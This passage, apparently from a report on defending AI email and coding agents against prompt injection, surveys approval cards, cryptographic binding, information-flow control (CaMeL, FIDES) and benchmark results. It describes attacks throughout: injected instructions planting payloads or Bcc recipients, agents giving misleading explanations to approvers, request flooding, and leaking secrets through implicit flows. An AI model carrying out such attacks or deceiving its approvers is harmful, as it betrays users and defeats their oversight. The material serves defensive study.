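Rules about characters or formatting cannot detect that an account number belongs to an attacker, that a supplier invented a safety test, or that a code change leaves out a permission check. An attacker can also get around these rules by having the agent write a stolen price in plain words in the body of the email.

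Cleaning still makes such payloads somewhat easier to catch, because the reviewer and any later check work from the real text. For example, a program that compares the account number with earlier invoices won't miss a match because of an invisible character. But a tidy draft with a label such as "cleaned" could make Ruth less careful, so the label should state only which elements the cleaner removed.

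### Cleaning before the approval

Cleaning also does little if it happens too late, as in SearchLeak. Copilot Chat now checks a link's reputation when the user clicks it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat gets SafeLinks protection and more*. This is a useful extra check in a chat, but it can't help a reviewer who approves a draft without clicking the links. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes better-timed cleaning for the notes that Copilot keeps between conversations. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot saves anything.

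If a mail server cleans a message after Ruth has approved it, the message sent is different from the one she read. The difference is usually harmless, but deleting the wrong invisible characters could reverse the meaning of a sentence. Marketing services make similar changes. Microsoft explains that ActiveCampaign, the platform that carried February's spam, replaces every link in a message with an address on its own tracking domains, so a reviewer who checked the original links has not seen the ones recipients get.

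The bytes that the reviewer sees on the screen and approves must therefore be the bytes that the system sends. If d is the agent's draft and C(d) is the cleaned version, the requirement is

reviewed draft = sent draft = C(d)

It helps if cleaning a clean draft changes nothing:

C(C(d)) = C(d)

If cleaning a draft twice gives the same result as cleaning it once, the sending program can run the cleaner again just before sending the message and hold the message if any byte changes. Unicode normalization has this property. The Unicode Consortium also guarantees that normalized text will stay normalized in later versions of the standard, as long as it contains no unassigned code points.

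Joining two normalized texts can produce one that isn't normalized, for example if the second starts with an accent that combines with the last letter of the first. A signature or legal footer can also contain its own links and images. The mail program should therefore add any signature or footer, and replace any links it will track, before it cleans the draft and shows it to Ruth. If anyone edits the draft afterwards, it has to be cleaned and reviewed again.

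## Tying the approval to an accurate display

Cleaning a draft does little good if Ruth then sees only the agent's account of it, or if the agent can swap in another draft after she approves. A safe approval therefore needs both trusted rendering and binding. Trusted rendering means that code the agent can't influence produces the display from the pending action itself. Binding means that the approval is valid only for that exact action.

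A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. If a mail program shows Ruth the real draft but records only that she approved "an email to the supplier", the agent can change the text before it goes out. At Bybit, the wallet carried out exactly the operation that the three executives had signed, but the display hadn't shown them that operation accurately.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for agents that buy things, has a milder version of the display problem. Its sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the approval is tied to the payee's identifier, so two payees can look the same on the card. The protocol's checks did reject every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to use its approvals for payments the user hadn't approved.

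### The rule for European payments

European banks must meet both requirements when a customer pays online. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, and it may accept each code only once.

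If malware changes the account number after Ruth approves a payment, her code no longer matches the payment details and the bank refuses the payment. The bank may skip this check for some payments of up to €30 and for payees on a list the customer has created. Changing that list requires full authentication, for much the same reason that Ruth should approve new contacts separately.

A new Payment Services Regulation will probably keep the rule. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) still links each remote payment to a specific amount and payee, and would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December.

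The new rules would also make banks refund customers who were tricked by someone posing as their bank. Dynamic linking can't stop that fraud, because the customer sees the true amount and payee and approves them. It also wouldn't help if Ruth's agent took an account number from an attacker's email and the bank displayed that number correctly. Another part of the regulation would help more, by extending to every transfer a check that the payee's name matches the account number. This gives the payer a comparison that doesn't depend on the email.

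### From the agent's request to the executed action

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published a design called Agent Step-Up, which applies the idea of dynamic linking to any action by an agent. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate computer that stands between the agent and the mail servers, files and payment services it uses. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to email a report to her director, and an attacker has steered the agent into adding a blind copy. The design works like this:

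1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, with an explanation if it wishes.
2. The gateway reduces the request to a canonical description, which lists the tool, every recipient, every other value and its type, and an expiry time. It writes email addresses in lower case and file paths in full, so that different spellings of the same value give the same result. The agent's explanation is not part of the description.
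3. The gateway's policy allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If the action needs approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. Ruth opens a page on her phone, which comes straight from the gateway. It shows a card that the gateway has generated from the stored description, with both recipients in the title.
5. If Ruth approves, her phone signs a number that depends on the description's digest.
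6. The agent asks again, quoting the reference number, and the gateway executes the stored description once. If the agent sends different details this time, the gateway refuses.

A digest, also called a hash, is a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from data. The same data always give the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The gateway uses a formula called SHA-256, whose digests are 64 hexadecimal digits long. Two descriptions could in principle share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. Slightly simplified, the calculation is

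h = H(Δ)

c = H(h, id, n)

where Δ is the canonical description, H is the formula, h is the digest, id is the reference number and n is a random number that the gateway uses only once. The phone signs c with a secret key that never leaves it. The signature is therefore useless for any other action, and the agent can't use it a second time.

The card has to withstand the tricks described earlier. It replaces invisible characters with visible codes, replaces long runs of blank characters with a marker showing how many there are, and flags recipients the user hasn't written to before. It shortens long values and provides a button to expand them. It collapses the agent's explanation at the bottom and labels it as untrusted.

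The phone doesn't display what it signs, so Ruth still depends on the gateway's page. Someone who broke into the gateway could show her one card and have her sign another, much as the Lazarus Group did with Safe's web page. An attacker who can only plant text in an email couldn't do this.

The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that the gateway executes only what the person approved. The proof assumes that the page shows the action accurately, that an attacker can't register a phone in the person's name, and that the person bases the decision on the card rather than the agent's explanation. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

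### What the tests found

As the design would suggest, the gateway's binding always stopped the four attacks that the researchers tried after the approval, such as swapping the details or using the approval twice. The same attacks succeeded every time when the approval named only a session.

Language models acted as the approvers in tests of the display. In the blind-copy test described earlier, 15 approvals became refusals with the trusted card. One model had approved the action without the card, writing that it "matches the user's request exactly". When shown the card, the same model refused because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

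Across 23 attacks, the trusted card raised the models' catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models never caught an added recipient from the description alone, because the text gave no sign of one. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses even without the card, because the agent's description repeated the address. With the card, they did worst on changed values that looked plausible, catching 88%, since an exact display doesn't show which of two reasonable amounts is right.

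With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, up from none with the description. This figure is probably too high, because the messages contained placeholder text instead of real contents, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%, though a fuller display does give an approver more to object to.

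An approval card designed for payments, which shows only the payee and amount, is too sparse for other actions. In a test with a simulated person, 20% of attacks got through with such a card, compared with 6% with the full card. The sparse card left out an email's subject, text and any extra recipient.

The agent's explanation may be best left off the card. In 609 simulated attacks, the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. When the simulated person believed the explanation, 54% of the attacks succeeded, with or without a trusted card above it. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The language models paid little attention to the explanation once they had the card, but we don't know whether people would do the same.

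Moving the approval to a phone had no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated person, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, no experiment let the attacker tamper with the computer's screen, which is the main danger a separate phone protects against. The phone's signature also lets an outsider verify the approval later. European payment law leaves this choice to the bank, and the European Banking Authority says the bank doesn't have to compute the code on the payer's device.

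Neither binding nor trusted rendering stops an agent from flooding a person with requests. Without limits, an agent that flooded a simulated person always got a harmful request approved. With the gateway's limits, which include one open request per session and a lockout after three refusals, floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. These rates depend on the researchers' guesses about how often a person overlooks each kind of change.

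The gateway offers an "allow similar" box to reduce the number of requests. Ticking it creates a standing permission that fixes the recipient but can let the agent choose any amount up to a cap and any text up to a certain length. In one test, the agent tried to redirect a message to a new recipient. The standing permission cut the attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero with a simulated person who read the main fields, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 with a careless one. It would also be risky for Ruth, because her attacker is the recipient. Once she had ticked the box for the supplier, the agent could put the price in the next email without showing her a new card.

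The study had no human subjects, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.98 applies only to software approvers. Earlier experiments found that people often approve harmful actions that are plainly visible.

### Long documents and short cards

A card can state a recipient or an amount exactly because each is short and has one meaning, which isn't true of a contract or a large code change. An approval can still be bound to these, since the digest of a forty-page contract is no longer than that of a one-line email. The European rule already covers long lists. EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, a reply to a question about batches that may contain thousands of account numbers, requires the authentication code to be linked to every number, and any addition, change or deletion must invalidate the code. A computer can easily enforce this, but hardly anyone would read thousands of account numbers before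 approving.

A shorter display has to leave something out. Suppose a card holds 500 characters and a document 20,000, with 100 possible symbols for each character. The average number of possible documents per card is

100^20,000 / 100^500 = 10^39,000

Nearly all of these documents are gibberish, but sensible ones have the same problem. "Supply contract, standard terms, payment within 30 days" describes many contracts, including one with a clause that lets the supplier raise its prices at will. If the card also showed the digest, a computer could tell these contracts apart, but Ruth couldn't learn anything about the clause from 64 digits.

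A language model's summary can help a reviewer find her way around a document, but she still needs trusted rendering to verify what the document contains. The model chooses what to include in the summary, and the attacker may have written parts of the document to influence that choice.

Ordinary code can still extract some exact facts from a long draft. For a contract, it can list the parties, the account numbers and the links. For a code change, it can list new dependencies, the registries they come from and any files that have become executable. If Ruth has already approved an earlier version of the contract, the card can show just the changes since then, and if there are few, the display is short and complete. None of this reveals that a permission check was never written, because the card shows only what the draft contains or changes.

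### Approvals that show consequences

Even a complete card can leave out the reason an action is harmful. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact recipient and file name wouldn't help, because both are correct.

A November 2026 study proposes an approval screen organised around the consequence of an action. The screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and links that action to the earlier steps in one statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the records behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

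The experiment with 80 volunteers mentioned earlier compared this screen with three others, and 20 people used each one.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
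| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from organising those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain.

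The statement has to come from somewhere more reliable than the agent. A separate monitor records what each tool actually did and keeps track of where every file came from, using the rule

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

which means that a new file keeps at least all the origins of the files used to make it. The rule is deliberately cautious. A file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it used. When the records are incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown.

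In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The monitor did worse against attacks designed to get around it. When some of its records were missing and it blocked every unknown case, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

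The volunteers always saw correct statements. A monitor that missed an origin could produce a reassuring statement about a dangerous file, and a reviewer who had come to trust the monitor might check less carefully. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing for this by showing people deliberately wrong statements.

Software can show the user how a command changes files without having to predict the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent's commands run but holds back their changes until the user accepts them. A request to build a program looks routine even if a malicious package will alter the user's settings during the build. With YoloFS, the user can see the altered settings file before accepting anything.

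Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them. Holding back changes doesn't stop a command from reading a secret key and sending it to an attacker, so YoloFS also controls access to sensitive files while the agent is working.

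## Keeping untrusted content out of drafts

An accurate approval card shows Ruth what is in a draft, but she still has to notice what is wrong with it. Information-flow control tries to keep some of these problems out of the draft before she sees it. Software labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, carries the labels along as the agent works, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. One rule might be that a recipient's address can never come from an outsider's text. The software can apply this rule without recognising an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

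### Labels that combine

The idea is much older than AI agents. In May 1976, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access controls of the time decided who could open a file but not where its contents could go afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret file might copy it into a public one. Denning's model gives every file and variable a security class. If a program computes a result from a and b and stores it in c, the model requires that

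class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c)

The arrow means "may flow to", and ⊕ gives the lowest class that both inputs may flow into. The classes form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have exactly one such lowest class. For example, a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

An agent's data needs two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records who could have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining them:

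readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(result) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

When an agent mixes data from different sources, fewer people are allowed to see the result and more people could have tampered with it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker, in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarter's sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read its next reply, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking, which prevents a leak.

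### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined exactly what it means for one group of users to have no influence on another. Group G does not interfere with group H if nothing that G does changes what H sees. For every user u in H and every sequence of commands w,

out(w, u) = out(w without G's commands, u)

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the system has carried out w. SRI, the research institute where they worked, says the theory has served well as a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

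A reply to an email can't meet this requirement as a whole, because the answer ought to depend on the question. A single field can. If e and e′ are any two emails that a supplier might send, the requirement for the recipient is

To(request, e) = To(request, e′)

In words, the draft goes to the same person whatever the supplier writes.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do next, so the email can affect every later decision. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the agent make its plan first. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its parts. If Ruth asks for a summary of a new supplier's email, addressed to her colleague Daniel, the design works like this:

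1. A planning model reads Ruth's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, get a summary, address a draft to Daniel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the email and stores it with a label recording where it came from.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns a summary. It has no tools, so it can't search the mailbox or send anything.
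4. The interpreter gives the summary the email's label, because the supplier could have influenced it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels of the values involved against a policy.

Suppose the email contains the white text from Ruth's earlier case, with its instruction to look up the current supplier's price. Only the quarantined model reads that text. Even if the model follows the instruction, it can only return a bad summary, because the plan has no step that looks up a price.

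The labels matter when the plan takes a value from the email. If Ruth asks the agent to write to whoever the supplier names as its contact, the quarantined model has to extract an address, and an attacker can supply a false one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's policies would block. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, but doesn't attempt such policies. It warns that separating the two models doesn't by itself protect the data passed between them.

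### FIDES labels the conversation

A complete plan is hard to write when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time. The conversation with the planning model has its own label, initially "trusted". When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text and gives the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can pass that name to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise the text. It can also read the text directly, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions.

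The planning model can also query the quarantined model and limit the answer to a fixed set of values. For example, if a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed by email, the first query only has to return whether there is a proposal. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of influence. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, and a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text.

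How much FIDES protects depends on the policy. In one example, Costa and colleagues require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. The email policy in their experiments was looser: it checked for unauthorised readers and untrusted links, but a failed check didn't block the email if the decision to send it came from a trusted conversation. This exception would often apply, because FIDES hides untrusted text to keep the conversation trusted. A firm that wants to keep an attacker's link out of its drafts needs a stricter rule.

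### The cost in completed tasks

Both systems' developers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It hides attackers' instructions in the material the agent reads. Costa and colleagues, using the older model GPT-4o, counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on.

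The reported zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but no real firm knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1, also an older model.

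| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with label checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 44%, and FIDES raised it to 61%. The loss was smallest in the office setting, where only 5% of tasks required the agent to choose its actions after seeing untrusted data, compared with 44% in the bank setting. Many of those bank tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

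Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest". But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger loss when they reran CaMeL on the bank tasks with two newer models. Turning on its policy checks lowered the share of tasks completed from 67% with one model and 71% with the other to 37.5% with both. Each rate comes from only 48 runs. The overall loss is probably smaller, because the bank is an unusually hard setting for this kind of defence.

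In the rerun, separating the two models also prevented most attacks without labels. Only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policy checks off, compared with none of 588 with them on. About two thirds of the attacks needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of transactions. The policy checks therefore stopped very few of these attacks, while reducing the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They would matter more against an attacker who targeted the values a plan takes from outside sources.

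Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, to reduce this drawback. It tries out its plan on an artificial copy of the bank, where nothing an attacker wrote can reach it, and then runs the plan on the real data. The plan can also endorse a value, declaring in advance that the agent may treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

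### One email, field by field

Suppose Ruth's agent has prepared the summary for Daniel, and the summary includes a link from the supplier's email. A reasonable policy would treat the draft like this:

| Field | Where the value came from | Who could have influenced it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | Ruth's request and her address book | Ruth | accept |
| Bcc | the plan left it empty | Ruth | accept |
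| Subject | the plan | Ruth | accept |
| Summary | the quarantined model, from the email | Ruth and the supplier | show to Ruth with a mark |
| Link | the email | the supplier | block |

The policy can accept the recipient because the supplier's email played no part in choosing it. This assumes that no outsider supplied the entry in Ruth's address book, so each entry needs a label too. If the address had come from the email, the policy would block it, however plausible it looked.

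The subject is safe because the planning model wrote it before anyone read the email. For the same reason, it is not very informative, perhaps "Summary of a supplier's email". A more informative subject taken from the email would need to be marked as the summary is.

The policy lets the summary through because blocking it would defeat the purpose of the request. The display shades the summary and adds a note that it is based on an outsider's email. The policy keeps the link out because Daniel could do harm by clicking on it and the summary makes sense without it. If Ruth decides he needs the link, she can read the full address and add it herself.

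A strict confidentiality policy would stop Ruth from sharing even a summary of the supplier's email with a colleague, because only she and the supplier are permitted to read it. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages allows this kind of sharing when the decision to send came from a trusted conversation, and otherwise asks the user. That suits Ruth's request, since she chose Daniel herself. But if the plan also fetched the current supplier's price, the same exception could let the agent send that price by mistake. A more careful policy would allow her to share only the email she named.

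### Flows that a label can miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Denning gives the example of an instruction that sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b starts at some other value and stays there, anyone who can see b learns that a is not 0. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

Fifty years later, Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL. Its interpreter raises a variable's label when an instruction changes the variable, but not when a secret condition makes the program skip that instruction. An attacker could use this to learn whether a customer's balance was above a certain amount. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its labels don't cover, so an attacker could extract a longer secret, such as a six-digit login code (about 20 bits), one bit at a time.

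They also found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted. This fault is closer to ordinary drafting, because email templates are full of such insertions. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow every flow within a program. The proof still relies on developers to label the data sources correctly, and an endorsement in the plan can override an integrity label.

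FIDES deliberately doesn't cover implicit flows, such as what an attacker can infer from whether Ruth's agent replied. It guarantees only that secret data doesn't pass directly to a public destination, because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read a secret. This is a sensible compromise for most drafts, because an attacker who learns one bit from whether the agent replied can't reconstruct a customer list.

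### False summaries and untrusted code

Information-flow control can guarantee that an outsider didn't choose the recipient, but not that the summary of an outsider's email is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. It could also get the quarantined model to leave out a price rise, or to report that Ruth had already agreed to one. Daniel might still act on the summary, even though its label would correctly show that the supplier could have influenced the text. A policy could allow only trusted text, but then Ruth couldn't send a summary of anything from outside the firm.

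The benchmark results understate this problem because Costa and colleagues discounted attacks that only changed the agent's words, such as one that made it recommend a particular place to a traveller. That is fair for a test of whether attackers can control the agent's actions, but in a draft such a recommendation is a hidden payload.

A value with a trusted label can still be wrong. For example, the agent can pick the wrong Daniel from a genuine address book.

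Labeling untrusted content is also of limited use when an agent writes code from a bug report. If a stranger wrote the report, they could have influenced every line of the repair, so the whole repair is untrusted. Passing it through a quarantined model doesn't change that. Since every line has the same label, a reviewer can't use the label to tell a planted flaw from the lines around it.

A team can limit the stranger's influence by letting the quarantined model return only a choice from a list, such as the file where the fault seems to be. In a project with 500 files, that choice carries about nine bits of information. The planning model could then examine the file and write the repair without reading the report. This might work for a crash that the team's own tests can reproduce, but many faults are hard to understand without the reporter's description, and somebody still has to review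 untrusted code for those.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

FIDES has been available to developers since May 2026 as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how it handles a bug report with a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent may read the file, but the contents are private, so the policy blocks the agent from posting a public comment afterwards. It also blocks the agent from changing any file while the untrusted report is in the conversation. Developers can set the software to send blocked actions to a person for approval, so both actions can reach the commit gate.

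Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot's command-line program, which so far covers only some tools. GitHub's connector for agents can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This is convenient, but material in a private repository isn't always safe. For example, a rules file with hidden instructions would be labeled trusted if someone copied it from an internet forum into a private repository.

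Forgetting to label a single tool can also let an attacker's text through unmarked, because the Agent Framework treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would mark a great deal of harmless data.

### When everything carries a mark

Labelling too much content as untrusted can make the system useless. Once an untrusted item enters the conversation, the Agent Framework treats everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted unless someone removes the item. This kind of over-labelling explains much of the ordinary agent's poor result in AgentDojo, where label checks cut its completion rate on Slack tasks from 87.6% to 17.1%.

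If the policy marks drafts and doesn't block them, the cost falls on the reviewer. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a payload, that every such draft carries a mark, and that a share m of the harmless drafts carries one too. Then

P(payload | mark) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × m)

If 90% of harmless drafts carry the mark, only about one marked draft in 900 is bad, and Ruth learns almost nothing from the mark. If 2% carry it, about one marked draft in 21 is bad, which is worth her attention. Most of Ruth's work involves suppliers' emails, so marking every draft that an outsider could have influenced would put her close to the 90% case.

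Labelling each field separately lets the software warn only about an untrusted recipient, link or account number, and lightly shade the rest of the text. Microsoft suggests that approval requests could also highlight where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to confidential data. Ruth would learn more from that than from the Agent Framework's current request, which shows the tool and the label that caused the block.

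Developers can also label content less cautiously. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer doesn't inherit the other messages' labels. They also mention treating a document as trusted once a classifier has found no injection in it. That would remove many untrusted labels, but an attack the classifier missed would reach the draft labeled as trusted.
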